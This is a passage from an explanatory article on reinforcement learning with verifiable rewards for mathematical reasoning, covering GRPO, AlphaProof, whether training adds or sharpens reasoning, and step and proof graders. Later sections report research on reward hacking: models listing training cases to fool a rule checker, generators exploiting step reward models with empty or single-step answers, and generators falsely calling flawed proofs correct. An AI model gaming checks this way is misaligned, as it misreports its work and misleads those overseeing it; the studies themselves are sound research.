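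If each attempt succeeds with probability p, a group of eight contains both right and wrong answers with probability 1 − p⁸ − (1 − p)⁸. This is more than 99% when p is 50%, about 57% at 10%, and under 8% at 1%. At 0.1% it is 0.8%, so the model needs about 125 groups, or 1,000 attempts, for each group it can learn from. For such hard problems, the chance of a mixed group grows only roughly in proportion to group size. With 64 attempts per question, as in *DeepSeekMath*, a problem with a 0.1% success rate gives a mixed group about 6% of the time. Very easy problems waste just as many attempts, since a mixed group is as unlikely at a 99% success rate as at 1%.

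A right answer gets more weight when it is rare. If only one of eight answers is right, it gets an advantage of about +2.65, but if four are right, each gets +1. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) attributes this to the division by the standard deviation, which is small when nearly all the answers are right or nearly all are wrong. The extra weight can't make up for groups that contain no right answers.

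AlphaZero largely avoids the difficulty because it plays against itself. Its opponent improves whenever it does, and one side's loss is the other's win, so it always has games that it could either win or lose. A fixed list of mathematics problems doesn't get harder as the model improves, so developers have to keep choosing new problems at the edge of the model's ability.

Developers can start by leaving out problems the model already solves easily. *Seed-Prover 1.5* (2025), which describes a system for writing formal proofs, dropped every training problem that the model had proved more than three times in a light trial. Cai and colleagues sort problems by the number of attempts the model needs for its first success, from one attempt for "easy" to more than 256 for "beyond". If too many problems are beyond the model, they mix in easier ones so that some attempts still succeed. They re-sort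 the problems after each round of training.

Choosing problems doesn't help with those the model can't solve at all, so Cai and colleagues also have a stronger "teacher" model write solutions to about 20 hard problems in each round. They fine-tune the model on these solutions before the reinforcement learning. On average, the share of test problems their models solved within 256 attempts was 10.3 percentage points higher than for models trained with ordinary RLVR. This gain can't be attributed entirely to the choice of problems, because the teacher's solutions also brought in reasoning from outside.

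Worked examples can serve as a temporary hint during training. In *Context Bootstrapped Reinforcement Learning*, Agashe, Srinivasa and colleagues (2026) put two solved problems before half the training questions at first, then steadily reduced that share to zero. They tried this on Q, an unusual programming language with little public code. Their model solved none of the test problems before training. After ordinary GRPO, it wrote valid Q 89% of the time but solved only 5% of the problems. After training with the temporary examples, it solved 26.3%, even though the test included no examples.

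The examples don't always help. With another learning algorithm, they raised the success rate on word sorting from 20% to 67% but lowered it on a matrix task from 8.7% to 1.7%. Agashe and colleagues suspect the examples must suit the structure of the task.

### AlphaProof

Google DeepMind's AlphaProof brought most of these ideas together in mathematics. It combines a language model with AlphaZero's learning method and writes its proofs in Lean, the language into which OpenAI later translated its Navier–Stokes proof. Learning from Lean's proof checks predates AlphaProof. *Automating Formal Verification with Agent-Guided Tree Search* (2026) traces the approach to Polu and colleagues, who applied expert iteration to Lean proofs in 2022.

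AlphaProof first needed problems to train on, since people had written few in Lean. According to *Lectures on AI for Mathematics* (2026), a version of Google's Gemini model translated about a million problems, from middle school to Olympiad level, into about 80 million formal statements. Some translations change the meaning, but this does little harm in training because Lean can check a proof of the altered problem just as well.

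A bad translation can also turn a true statement into a false one. AlphaProof looks for disproofs as well as proofs, because trying only to prove a false statement would give it nothing to train on. Google DeepMind's *AI achieves silver-medal standard solving International Mathematical Olympiad problems* (2024) describes a loop in which the system searches over possible proof steps, Lean checks the result, and each verified proof or disproof trains the language model, which then guides the search on harder problems.

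After weeks of this training, the system still could not solve the hardest contest problems. *Olympiad-Level Formal Mathematical Reasoning with Reinforcement Learning* (Hubert, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) describes using test-time reinforcement learning for these, in which the system generates up to millions of variants of the one problem it has to solve and trains on them. Rute (2024), summarising an interview with DeepMind's Pushmeet Kohli, gives examples of variants such as proving a statement only for even numbers, rational numbers, or numbers below some limit.

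Suppose AlphaProof has a one-in-a-billion chance per attempt of proving the original statement, but a one-in-ten chance of proving it for even numbers. Its attempts at the original will almost certainly all fail, but it will soon find proofs of the variant, and training on those proofs makes similar steps more likely. This may let it prove a harder variant, and eventually the original. The problem counts as solved only when Lean accepts a complete proof of the original statement.

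DeepMind tried AlphaProof on the six problems of the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, the leading contest for school pupils. It solved three of the five non-geometry problems, including the hardest, which only five contestants solved. A separate system, AlphaGeometry 2, solved the geometry problem. Together they earned 28 of 42 points, one short of a gold medal. They failed on both problems in combinatorics, the mathematics of counting and arrangement.

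The systems worked under easier conditions than the contestants in two ways. People translated the problems into Lean by hand, because a mistranslation would have meant proving the wrong thing. The systems also took up to three days on some problems, while contestants had two sessions of four and a half hours. AlphaProof spent part of that time learning from variants of the problems, so each of its hardest problems again required separate computation, as in a search without learning.

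Other provers have since done better on harder mathematics. *Automated Conjecture Resolution with Formal Verification* (2026) lists results on the 2025 Putnam, a 12-problem contest for university students. Seed-Prover 1.5 solved 11 of the problems, and two other systems, AxiomProver and Numina-Lean-Agent, solved all 12. Numina-Lean-Agent is Anthropic's general coding agent, Claude Code, with added tools for working in Lean, so by then a general model could guess well enough to solve the whole contest without going through a prover's training loop.

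## Whether training adds new reasoning or makes old reasoning more frequent

The large rise in R1-Zero's AIME score may mean that the model learned to solve problems it could never solve before, or only that it became more consistent on problems it already solved sometimes. Researchers call the second change sharpening, because training moves probability towards outputs the model already favours.

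Training helps someone who reads a single unchecked answer, whether it adds new reasoning or makes old reasoning more frequent. The difference matters more for a system that has a good verifier and can make many attempts. If training only makes old reasoning more frequent, a base model with enough attempts can solve everything its trained version can, and repeated guessing, checking and learning can't take a model far beyond what it learned from text.

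### Base models catch up

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, compared models before and after RLVR on mathematics, programming and problems that include pictures, with up to 1,024 attempts at each problem. The trained models solved more problems with one attempt, but the base models overtook them as the number of attempts grew into the tens or hundreds. On the Minerva mathematics benchmark, a base model with 32 billion parameters solved about 9 percentage points more of the problems than its trained version when each had 128 attempts.

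They also followed one model, Qwen2.5-7B, through a longer training run on 2,000 mathematics problems. The table gives its scores in percent on those problems and on 821 similar ones it did not train on.

| Training steps | pass@1, training problems | pass@256, training problems | pass@1, new problems | pass@256, new problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.9 | 67.2 | 10.2 | 69.1 |
| 150 | 26.1 | 66.3 | 25.1 | 68.3 |
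| 300 | 33.6 | 65.3 | 27.1 | 66.6 |
| 450 | 42.5 | 64.3 | 28.3 | 63.9 |

The first 150 steps brought most of the benefit on new problems and lowered coverage by less than one point. After that, pass@1 kept rising on the training problems but barely changed on the new ones, while coverage of the new problems fell by more than four points. Some of the lost coverage may therefore come from training too long on too few problems.

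Training can raise a model's average success rate while reducing the number of problems it can solve in many tries. Suppose a base model has a 5% chance of solving each of 80 problems and no chance of solving another 20. Its pass@1 is 4% and its pass@128 is about 80%. Training then raises the success rate to 60% on 60 of those 80 problems and lowers it to zero on the rest. Pass@1 rises to 36%, but pass@128 falls to 60%. This can happen because probabilities add up to 1, so making one approach more likely makes others less likely, including some that solved different problems. When Yue and colleagues made a trained model's sampling more random to restore some variety, its coverage improved a little but stayed below the base model's.

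The trained models also solved almost no problems that their starting models had not solved. On the 30 problems of the 2024 AIME, the base model solved 23 at least once and the trained model solved 19, all among those 23. On 51 programming problems, the trained model solved 20, and its starting model had solved 19 of those.

Yue and colleagues then asked whether the base model could have written the trained model's solutions. They measured this by perplexity,

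exp(−(1/T) Σ log P(yₜ | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁)),

where x is the problem, y₁ to y_T are the tokens of a solution, and P is the base model's probability for each token. A perplexity of 1 means that the base model predicts every token with certainty, and a perplexity of 2 means that on average each token is as hard to predict as a coin toss. The trained model's solutions had low perplexity, in the same range as the most typical of the base model's own solutions.

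By contrast, a smaller model trained on solutions written by DeepSeek-R1 still solved considerably more problems than its base model when both were given many attempts. The training had apparently added ways of reasoning that the base model lacked. Yue and colleagues concluded that training on a teacher model's solutions can add new reasoning, while current RLVR stays within the limits of the base model.

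This seems to conflict with AlphaZero, which started from random play and went on to beat the best chess programs. The paper's explanation is that a language model chooses among vastly more possible texts than a chess player has moves, and earns rewards only because pretraining has taught it to write sensible attempts. Attempts very different from what it learned in pretraining are nearly always nonsense and earn nothing, so the rewards reinforce what the model already does.

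### From pass@k to ability

Whether a base model "can" solve a problem is only a meaningful question for a stated number of attempts. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision*, a 2026 survey, notes that ordinary RLVR can't reach outputs whose starting probability is zero. But a language model gives every token some probability, so it could in principle write any proof unless the sampling method cuts off unlikely tokens. Yue and colleagues accept that even random tokens would eventually form a correct solution if k, the number of attempts, were astronomically large. If training raises a success rate from one in a billion to one in ten, the model has gained a new ability for every practical purpose, even though it could always have produced the solution in principle.

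Failing a fixed number of attempts is also weaker evidence that a model can't solve a problem than it may seem. Cai and colleagues calculate that 256 failures in a row show, with 95% confidence, only that the success rate is below about 1.2%. A problem with a success rate of 1 in 256 would count as solved in about 63% of tests of 256 attempts. Some problems will therefore move between the solved and unsolved lists by luck, even if the model doesn't change.

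Lucky guesses are another difficulty, since a model with more varied answers is more likely to hit the right number by accident. But they probably explain only a small part of Yue and colleagues' result. When the researchers examined the hardest solved problems by hand, most had at least one sound solution. Base models also caught up in programming, where a guess rarely passes all the tests.

The perplexity test is much less convincing. It covered two problems, and perplexity is an average over tokens, so it can hide a few unlikely but decisive ones. Suppose a solution has 1,000 tokens, and at ten of them the base model gives the needed token a chance of only 1 in 1,000. The solution is then 10³⁰ times less likely than if those ten tokens were certain, but its perplexity is only about 7% higher. A solution can therefore have a typical perplexity under the base model and still depend on a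 combination of tokens that the model would almost never produce.

### Borrowing a few tokens

In *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026) looked for such choices in a small model, Qwen3-4B-Base, and in a version they had trained with GRPO. On 120 AIME problems from 2022 to 2025, training raised pass@1 from 10.0% to 19.3%.

They then wrote solutions with both models at once. At every point, each model reads the text so far and names its most likely next token. If the two agree, the base model draws the next token in the usual way. If they disagree, the trained model's token goes in. This happened at about 4% of tokens, and the base model wrote everything else. The combined system reached a pass@1 of 18.4%, which is 90.5% of the gain from training. (The 95% confidence interval runs from 77% to 109%.)

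A few tokens can do this because the rest of the solution depends on them. The combined solutions averaged about 6,200 tokens, close to the trained model's 6,500 and nearly twice the base model's 3,200. The base model could evidently carry out most of the steps in a good solution, but it often didn't produce them on its own.

Zhang and colleagues also tried sharpening the base model without training. They used a sampling method designed to raise the probability of each whole answer to the fourth power, so that an answer twice as likely as another becomes 16 times as likely. On MATH-500, an easier set of problems, this added between 2.4 and 3.5 points to pass@1 in three models, while RLVR added about 13 in each. On the AIME it gave no consistent gain. The test doesn't rule out every kind of sharpening, because this sampler had trouble with long solutions. It left 22% of AIME answers unfinished,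 compared with 12% for ordinary sampling under the same length limit.

Forcing the base model to open with "Alright", as the trained model nearly always did, raised its pass@1 to 13.2%, about a third of the way to the trained model's. The later borrowed tokens added another 5.2 points. Most were ordinary changes of wording, and no simple rule that Zhang and colleagues tried could replace them. For example, the trained model wrote "Wait" about six times per solution, often before checking something, but a rule that made the base model write "Wait" at similar places cut its pass@1 to 4.5%.

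After the same opening, using the base model's own most likely token at the points of disagreement gave only 14.7%. So training changed which token was most likely at a few important points, rather than only making the base model's most likely tokens more frequent. This fits the conclusion of *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (2026) that, in arithmetic, RLVR changes a model's output probabilities but leaves its internal representations of reasoning errors largely unchanged.

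With 256 attempts at each problem, the combined system also solved the most problems, at 67.5%, compared with 61.6% for the base model and 61.4% for the trained model. Its lead over the trained model is statistically clear, but its lead over the base model might be due to chance. The result weakens one step in Yue and colleagues' argument, because a trained model's choices can be more useful than its own coverage suggests. It also means that accuracy can improve without a loss of coverage, although this method requires running two models at every token. Zhang and colleagues are careful not to claim that training created solutions the base model could never reach.

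### Choosing and improving known methods

Nobody knows exactly which methods an ordinary base model picked up from its training text. Krishnamurthy, Huang and Rajaraman (2026) avoided this problem in *Select and Improve* by inventing a task and teaching a model the methods for solving it. The model did arithmetic on the numbers 0 to 10, which wrap around like hours on a clock, and the numbers had new, shuffled names in each problem. In an evaluation problem, the model starts with a known number and applies a list of operations. In an inversion problem, it is given the result and has to find the starting number.

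The model could work forward, applying the operations in order, which suits evaluation. It could also work backward from the result, undoing the last operation first, which suits inversion. Either method can in principle solve both kinds of problem, but the less suitable one requires awkward algebra.

Krishnamurthy and colleagues fine-tuned three copies of a small model on worked solutions with two to five operations. They used only forward solutions for one copy, only backward solutions for another, and a random mix of both for the third. All three copies solved about 80% of problems of that length. The researchers then trained each copy with RLVR, either on problems of the same length or on longer ones with six to nine operations. The table shows pass@1, in percent, on the longer problems.

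| Methods taught | Type of problem | Before RLVR | After RLVR on short problems | After RLVR on long problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forward | Evaluation | 97.1 | 91.7 | 99.3 |
| Forward | Inversion | 10.7 | 9.3 | 11.0 |
| Backward | Evaluation | 11.9 | 10.1 | 11.6 |
| Backward | Inversion | 38.9 | 25.6 | 96.0 |
| Both | Evaluation | 64.3 | 91.5 | 97.1 |
| Both | Inversion | 27.1 | 32.2 | 94.1 |

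The copy that could use both methods learned which to use in about 40 training steps. Getting better at a method took longer and required harder problems. The backward copy's score on long inversion problems rose from 39% to 96% after training on long problems, but fell after training on short ones.

Neither of the single-method copies discovered the other method. Their scores on the type of problem their method didn't suit stayed near 11%, only slightly better than picking one of the 11 numbers at random. Many of the rewarded answers to these problems were probably lucky, so training had little good reasoning to build on.

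The experiment may also explain why some habits become more common during RLVR. When 90% of the training problems were evaluation problems, the copy that could use both methods worked forward about 90% of the time. Similarly, R1-Zero may have started rechecking its work more often because it could already do so and rechecking suited its training problems.

These results support Yue and colleagues' claim that training doesn't produce new methods, but not the broader claim that it doesn't extend a model's abilities. The model improved from 39% to 96% on problems longer than any in its worked examples, which is a useful gain even though it used an old method. But this was one small model trained for at most 1,000 steps, so its failure to invent a method doesn't show that larger models would fail too.

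### Combining old skills

A new solution can consist entirely of familiar steps, so it matters whether RLVR can teach a model to combine skills it learned separately. Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, argue that it can. Their model predicts what a function will do to a string of letters. For example, if g adds an x to the end of a word and f reverses the word, then f(g(cat)) is xtac. The model already knew the individual functions, and reinforcement learning taught it to apply one to the output of another. Yuan and colleagues count this as a new skill.

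Krishnamurthy and colleagues got a different result with their clock arithmetic. They joined several problems into a chain, so that the answer to one became a number in the next. A model that could do the separate parts did not improve at chains of three to five parts, however long it trained on them. When its worked examples had included some two-part chains, the same training improved it substantially. They note that this conflicts with Yuan and colleagues' result, and suggest that the model needs to have seen some problems combined before reinforcement learning can extend that skill.

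Later experiments suggest that the starting success rate explains much of the disagreement. In *Compositional Self-Improvement* (2026), a model trained directly on chains of four string functions stayed below 3% accuracy. A warm-up with examples of combined functions raised accuracy to about 40%, and reinforcement learning then raised it to about 50%, with less total training than the direct approach. A model that almost never completes a chain has very few successes to learn from. Krishnamurthy and colleagues' model had no two-part chains to practise on before the longer ones.

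The separate skills also have to be good enough. In *Atomic Skills are the Prerequisite*, Cheng, Yin and colleagues (2025) taught a small model some facts from thousands of made-up biographies and gave it other facts only in the text of a question. For example, a question might say who the new editor is and ask for the occupation of the editor's business partner, so the model would have to remember who the partner was and what they did. They first taught the model to answer questions from memory and questions from text, then used reinforcement learning on questions that needed both, which nearly doubled its accuracy. When they had taught it only one of the two skills, the model didn't generalise well after the same reinforcement learning.

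They checked their result with pass@k. When the model had learned both skills separately, reinforcement learning kept it clearly ahead of its starting point even at 512 attempts. When they had instead fine-tuned it on the combined questions, the starting model caught up within about 32 attempts. So reinforcement learning can appear to sharpen existing abilities or add a new one, depending on what the model learned beforehand. However, the separate questions already required up to five linked facts, so the model had practised chaining facts. It only had to learn to chain across memory and text, which makes the result easier to reconcile with Krishnamurthy and colleagues' failure.

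*RL Post-Training Builds Compositional Reasoning Strategies* leaves less doubt about what the base model knew, because it used a small artificial language of rules for rewriting symbols. The experimenters knew what the model had seen in pretraining and could inspect every step it took. After reinforcement learning that rewarded only the final answer, the model solved new problems that the pretrained model rarely solved even with far more attempts. Fine-tuning on successful attempts alone improved the model at first but then stopped helping.

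Practising single steps is usually not enough to teach a model to combine them. He, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, trained models either on single operations, such as inserting a number into a list, or on whole sequences of operations. Training on single operations improved those operations but did little for sequences, whereas training on sequences improved both. The difference was greatest on tasks where the model had to work out several branches and then merge them. On these tasks, models trained on single operations got nearly all the single operations right, but their accuracy on the full task soon fell to almost zero as the task grew longer. *OMEGA* (2025) found that after reinforcement learning, models often scored above 69% on separate mathematical skills but mostly failed problems that needed two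 of them together.

Some combinations are harder to learn than others. In the game Countdown, players combine given numbers to reach a target. Park, Kaur and Arora (2025) found in *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?* that a trained model could solve problems with more numbers than its training problems had, using unseen arrangements of operations. It learned balanced arrangements such as (a + b) × (c + d) before deeply nested ones, and it kept having trouble with expressions nested on the right, such as a − (b × (c + d)).

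*Composition-RL* (Xu, Bai and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence from ordinary mathematics too. It linked existing problems in pairs, so that a model had to solve the first to get a number needed in the second. A 30-billion-parameter model trained on the linked problems reached a pass@1 of 47.7% on the 2024 AIME, compared with 25.2% after training on the same number of original problems. However, the linked problems were also harder. In a smaller model's training, about 75% of the original problems had become so easy that every attempt succeeded, which left nothing to learn from them. The gain may therefore come partly from difficulty and not from learning to combine, and pass@1 can't separate the two.

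RLVR thus seems most likely to produce a new combination of skills when the model already has each skill, gets at least a few combined problems right, and practises on problems that require the combination. A model that has already learned the combination can only become more consistent at it.

### Longer training and outside help

Most of these training runs were fairly short. In *ProRL* (2025), Liu, Diao and colleagues argued that prolonged reinforcement learning expands what a model can solve. According to the summary of their results in *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision*, coverage kept growing on some difficult programming tasks and some tasks unlike those in training, but levelled off on others.

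*On the Primacy Bias in RLVR Training* (2026) offers an explanation for this mixed result. Hard problems add little to a model's average score during training, but they do the most to expand the range of problems it can solve. A long run gives the model time to make progress on them, especially in an unfamiliar field where it starts badly. In a familiar field, fewer problems remain for it to learn to solve. Qwen2.5-7B, for example, could already solve about two-thirds of Yue and colleagues' problems within 256 attempts before RLVR.

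Longer training is not enough by itself, since more steps on the same 2,000 problems reduced that model's coverage. ProRL's case for longer training is therefore strongest when there are still many problems the model solves only occasionally, and much weaker when the model has mostly mastered a fixed list.

Cai and colleagues changed the problems as the model improved and added a few solutions from a stronger model. Each of their five models received a total of 60 to 103 of these solutions over three rounds. Pass@256 rose by an average of 9.8 percentage points over the base models, while ordinary RLVR lowered it by 0.5.

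In 538 pairings of a model with a problem, the base model failed to solve the problem within 256 attempts. After the training, the model solved the problem in 226 of these pairings, but it failed in 38 others where the base model had succeeded. If only luck had changed, the gains and losses should have been about equal, so most of the improvement is real.

But ordinary RLVR changed some models a lot, even though its average effect was small. It cut Llama-3.1-8B's pass@256 on MATH-500 from 73.6% to 55.4%. It raised Qwen3-8B's pass@256 on the 2025 AIME from 12.2% to 36.7%, slightly more than the new method did, and without any teacher. So ordinary RLVR can sometimes expand coverage, even by the measure that Yue and colleagues used against it.

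The low starting scores are a reason for caution. Cai and colleagues' Qwen3-8B solved 23.3% of the 2024 AIME and 12.2% of the 2025 AIME within 256 attempts. Zhang and colleagues' base version of Qwen3-8B solved 68.3% of the problems from 2022 to 2025, also within 256 attempts. Something in the set-up, perhaps a tight limit on answer length, probably lowered the first model's scores. If so, part of its improvement may come from adapting to that set-up, which is useful but isn't new mathematical reasoning.

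### New proofs from the strongest systems

All these experiments used models that are small by the standards of 2026. The strongest systems have meanwhile produced new mathematics. In October 2026 OpenAI released an AI-generated proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a central open problem in theoretical computer science. The conjecture implies that for many optimisation problems, even slightly beating the standard approximate methods is as hard as solving some of the hardest problems exactly. According to Scott Aaronson's blog post *The Mathocalypse* (October 2026), Dana Moshkovitz, a complexity theorist who had worked on the conjecture for years, said that the proof contains a completely new construction.

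djbinder's *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (December 2026), published on the forum LessWrong, counted 32 of the 100 most-discussed open problems in mathematics as resolved within six months, during a wave of AI results. It found no support for the idea that AI systems mostly succeed by trying huge numbers of examples until one refutes a conjecture. Among the top 300 problems, counterexamples made up about a fifth of the AI results, compared with a quarter of human results over the previous decade.

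These proofs are strong evidence that such systems do more than repeat arguments from their training text. If a base model does limit what training can reach, that limit can lie beyond what mathematicians had proved. But the proofs don't show how much of the novelty came from reinforcement learning.

A large search can find outputs that its generator almost never produces, so it might find a new construction even if reinforcement learning had not made that construction more likely. Pretraining, reinforcement learning, search and human help all contributed to OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof, and we can't tell from the finished proof which of them mattered most.

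A construction that is new to mathematicians may also be a combination of steps the base model could already perform. This would be consistent with the experiments on combining skills, but also with a base model that could occasionally find the combination without further training.

To separate these possibilities, researchers would have to run the same search with the base model and the trained one, on the same budget, and compare what each proves. Even then, a failure by the base model would be hard to interpret, because base models have had little practice working for hours with tools and other agents and might fail for that reason rather than for lack of mathematical ideas.

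## Right answers from wrong reasoning, and checking the steps

A bad method can give a right answer. For example, striking out the sixes in 16/64 leaves 1/4, which is correct. Two mistakes can also give a right answer if they cancel out. Suppose a model solves the equation 5 − 2x = −7 in two steps.

1. It subtracts 5 from both sides and writes −2x = 12. The right-hand side should be −12.
2. It divides both sides by −2 and writes x = 6. From its own previous line, it should have got −6.

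The two sign errors cancel, and 6 is the right answer, so the solution earns full reward. On the next equation the model may make only one of these errors and get the answer wrong.

Lucky answers are more common when there are few answers to choose from. Suppose a model finds a valid argument 20% of the time and otherwise picks an answer at random. On true-or-false questions it is right 60% of the time, and two-thirds of its right answers have no valid argument behind them. With four options, that share falls to half. It is 29% if the answer is a whole number from 1 to 10, and 0.4% for the AIME's range of 0 to 999.

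Real mistakes aren't random, though, and some lead to the right answer even on the AIME. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (Wen, Liu and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from the 2024 contest, a problem about a rhombus whose diagonals cross at the origin. The base model Qwen2.5-32B wrongly assumed that the rhombus was a square, then placed the crossing point somewhere other than the origin. It still gave the correct answer, 480, which it may have memorized from its training text.

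### How often it happens

When a model reaches the right answer, its solution rarely contains a wrong step on easy problems but often does on hard ones. For *ProcessBench* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), experts with doctoral-level training in mathematics looked for the first wrong step in 3,400 solutions by twelve open models. Among solutions with the right answer, 3.5% had a wrong step on grade-school problems, 18.8% on the MATH benchmark, and 32.2% and 51.8% on two sets of olympiad-level problems. Some of these errors were missing justifications rather than false statements. The exact figures are uncertain because the experts disagreed so often that Zheng and colleagues discarded about 30% of the solutions.

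Newer models still make such mistakes. On the engineering problems in *EngTrace* (2025), the five best models got nearly all the final answers right, but an automatic check found arithmetic slips in 0.6% to 14.3% of the solutions with correct answers. A solution that misstates a rule but calculates the right number passes all the benchmark's automatic checks, so only a reader can catch the error.

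These results can be consistent with the hand checks by Yue and colleagues, who counted how many solved problems had at least one valid chain of thought. Among grade-school problems that their models solved in fewer than 5% of attempts, the base model had a valid chain for 24 of the 25 it solved, and the model trained with RLVR had one for 23 of 25. On the hardest AIME problems, the counts were 5 of 6 for the base model and 4 of 6 for the trained one. One valid chain per problem is a much easier standard to meet. If half of all right answers come from flawed chains, a problem with five right answers still has a 97% chance of having at least one valid chain.

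### Whether rewarding answers also rewards good reasoning

RLVR may favour valid reasoning even though it checks only answers. Wen and colleagues prove this for GRPO under one main assumption, that valid chains reach right answers more often than invalid ones. Let p be the share of chains that are valid, α the chance that a valid chain ends in the right answer, and β the same chance for an invalid chain. In a large group of attempts, the average advantages are

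valid chains: (1 − p)(α − β)/σ

invalid chains: −p(α − β)/σ,

where σ is the standard deviation of the rewards. If α is larger than β, training makes valid chains more likely on average.

For example, let p be 20%, α 90% and β 30%. Valid chains then get an average advantage of about +0.97, and invalid ones about −0.24. But an invalid chain that happens to reach the right answer gets +1.18, the same as a valid chain that does. The theorem therefore applies only to the average over invalid chains, and training could still strengthen a particular bad method. A shortcut that works on 95% of the training problems would gain more than valid reasoning that works on 90%. Wen and colleagues accept that training could reinforce mistaken habits in this way.

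They also propose a stricter version of pass@k, called CoT-Pass@K, which counts an attempt only if both its answer and its chain of thought are correct. Qwen2.5-32B caught up with its RLVR-trained version on ordinary pass@k, as in Yue and colleagues' experiments. On the stricter measure, the trained model stayed ahead on the 2024 and 2025 AIME, even with 1,024 attempts. It gained little on two easier benchmarks and nothing on Minerva, which includes many physics problems.

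This is good evidence that pass@k can hide an improvement in reasoning, but it depends heavily on the judge. An 8-billion-parameter model judged each chain three times, and Wen and colleagues checked some of the hard cases by hand. The judge was trained on outputs from DeepSeek-R1, which was itself trained with RLVR, so it may have favoured the trained model's style, and repeating the judgement would not remove that bias.

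In their own training run, rewarding correct answers improved reasoning only slowly. After 180 steps, the model got nearly every answer right on the easier training questions, but a substantial share of those right answers still had flawed reasoning. By then, nearly every attempt at these questions earned the same reward, so GRPO had almost nothing to learn from them.

### Listing answers instead of finding a rule

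A model can sometimes satisfy the checker without doing the reasoning. In *LLMs Gaming Verifiers*, Helff, Delfosse and colleagues (2026) gave models descriptions of eastbound and westbound trains and asked for a general rule that separates them. A good answer might be "a train goes east if it has a red car". The checker tested only whether the rule gave the right direction for every train in the problem. Some models listed the eastbound trains instead of finding a general rule ("train 0 goes east, train 1 goes east", and so on).

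To detect this, Helff and colleagues gave the trains and cars new names and ran the check again. A real rule about red cars still works, but a list of the old names fails. The table shows the results on the 250 hardest tasks.

| Model | Found a real rule | Passed only with the original names |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 50% | 0.4% |
| GPT-5 Mini, high effort | 44% | 24% |
| GPT-5 Mini, low effort | 8% | 0% |
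| GPT-5 Nano | 3% | 74% |
| OLMo-3.1 32B | 2% | 3% |
| GPT-4o | 1% | 0% |

None of the models without RLVR used the trick. Two open models with RLVR didn't either, but OLMo-3.1, which had more of the same training than one of those two, sometimes did. GPT-5 once made its list look like a rule, in which a train goes east if it has this particular car, or that one, and so on.

The comparison between companies' models is only suggestive, because OpenAI has not published how it trained them. Helff and colleagues therefore trained two copies of a 7-billion-parameter model, changing only the checker. With the original checker, the reward kept rising after about step 250 while the score on renamed trains levelled off, and by step 500 the gap between them was about 3.5 points out of 10. When the reward included the renaming test, almost no gap appeared. A better check of the answer was enough here,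 because renaming the trains immediately exposes an answer that only lists them. Most mathematical problems have no such test, so the checker has to examine the reasoning.

### Scoring each step

A process reward model, or step reward model, scores each step of a solution. Developers can train one on steps that people have marked as right or wrong, as in PRM800K, a dataset of solutions to MATH problems. Human labels are expensive, and about 20% of those in PRM800K are wrong, according to *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies.

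Math-Shepherd, another step reward model, was trained on automatic labels. A language model writes several continuations from each step, and the step's label is the share that reach the known answer. If six of eight succeed, the label is 0.75. This method doesn't need people to label the steps, but it measures how promising a step is, not whether it is valid. A wrong step gets a high label if the model usually corrects it later, and a valid step gets a low one if the rest of the solution is too hard for the model.

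With step scores, training can reward the sound steps of a failed solution and penalise the mistake that ruined it. Step scores can also guide a search away from bad beginnings. But Zheng and colleagues found that early step-scoring models generally failed on problems harder than those in their training data, and did worse than general language models asked to criticise each step.

A more serious problem appears when a generator trains on the scores. In *Reward Under Attack*, Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues (2026) used GRPO to train a small model on AIME problems, with a step reward model's scores as the only reward. When Skywork was the scorer, the reward rose from about 0.1 to more than 0.8, but the share of right answers never went above 4%.

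They then reworded the trained model's solutions to new problems, keeping the mathematics the same. Training had raised the average score from 0.246 to 0.641, and rewording lowered it to 0.472, so 43% of the gain came from style. The other 57% didn't necessarily come from better reasoning, because almost all the answers were still wrong.

A second scorer, from the Qwen family, failed in a different way. It checks steps for errors, and a solution gets the score of its worst step. The generator learned to write only "Alright, let's solve this problem step by step." That sentence contains no mistakes, so it earned full marks, and accuracy fell to zero.

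Tiwari and colleagues used a very small generator and no answer check, so these are probably extreme cases, but other experiments found similar failures. In *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (2026), a generator trained only on step scores began giving empty or very short answers after about 30 rounds. When the experimenters trained the scorer on different labels, the empty answers disappeared, but the generator began putting its whole solution into one long step, which also exploited the scorer.

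*EST-PRM* (2026) tested five public scorers on 4,687 solutions, changing the solutions in ways that did not affect their correctness. Two scorers were most sensitive to the position of steps and two others to added steps. A scorer that does best on ordinary solutions can therefore do worse once the format changes. *A Survey of Process Reward Models* (2025) warns that generators can exploit step scores with long but empty steps, and finds rewards based on known answers harder to exploit. Tiwari and colleagues recommend combining step scores with answer-based rewards, which at least stops an empty answer from earning full reward.

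### Grading whole proofs

Proofs often have no final answer, so checking answers doesn't help with them. In *DeepSeekMath-V2*, Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) trained a language model to grade whole proofs written in ordinary mathematical language, then used its grades to train a model to write proofs.

1. They collected 17,503 contest problems and had a model write proofs. Experts scored a sample of these, giving 1 for a complete and rigorous proof, 0.5 for one with minor errors or gaps, and 0 for a fundamentally flawed one.
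2. They trained a verifier to describe a proof's faults and then score it. Its reward was 1 − |s′ − s|, where s′ is its score and s is the experts'.
3. The verifier could still earn full reward by inventing faults in a bad proof, as long as the score was right. Shao and colleagues therefore trained a "meta-verifier" to judge whether the faults were real and justified the score, and made its verdict part of the verifier's reward.
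4. They trained a generator to write a proof and then assess it. The verifier's score for the proof made up 76% of the reward, and the quality of the self-assessment made up 24%.
5. The improved generator wrote proofs with subtler faults. The verifier examined each new proof many times, and the meta-verifier checked the faults it reported. If enough of the harshest reports held up, the proof got their score, and if no real fault turned up, it got 1. Unclear cases went to experts or were dropped. The newly scored proofs then served to train the verifier further.

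The reward in step 4 favors honest self-assessment. A generator that writes a worthless proof and describes its faults accurately gets 0.24, while one that calls the same proof perfect gets 0. The reward was needed because the generator had tended to declare its proofs correct even when the verifier easily found faults. In the last two rounds of training, the automatic scores in step 5 replaced human scoring entirely, and in spot checks they agreed well with experts' judgments.

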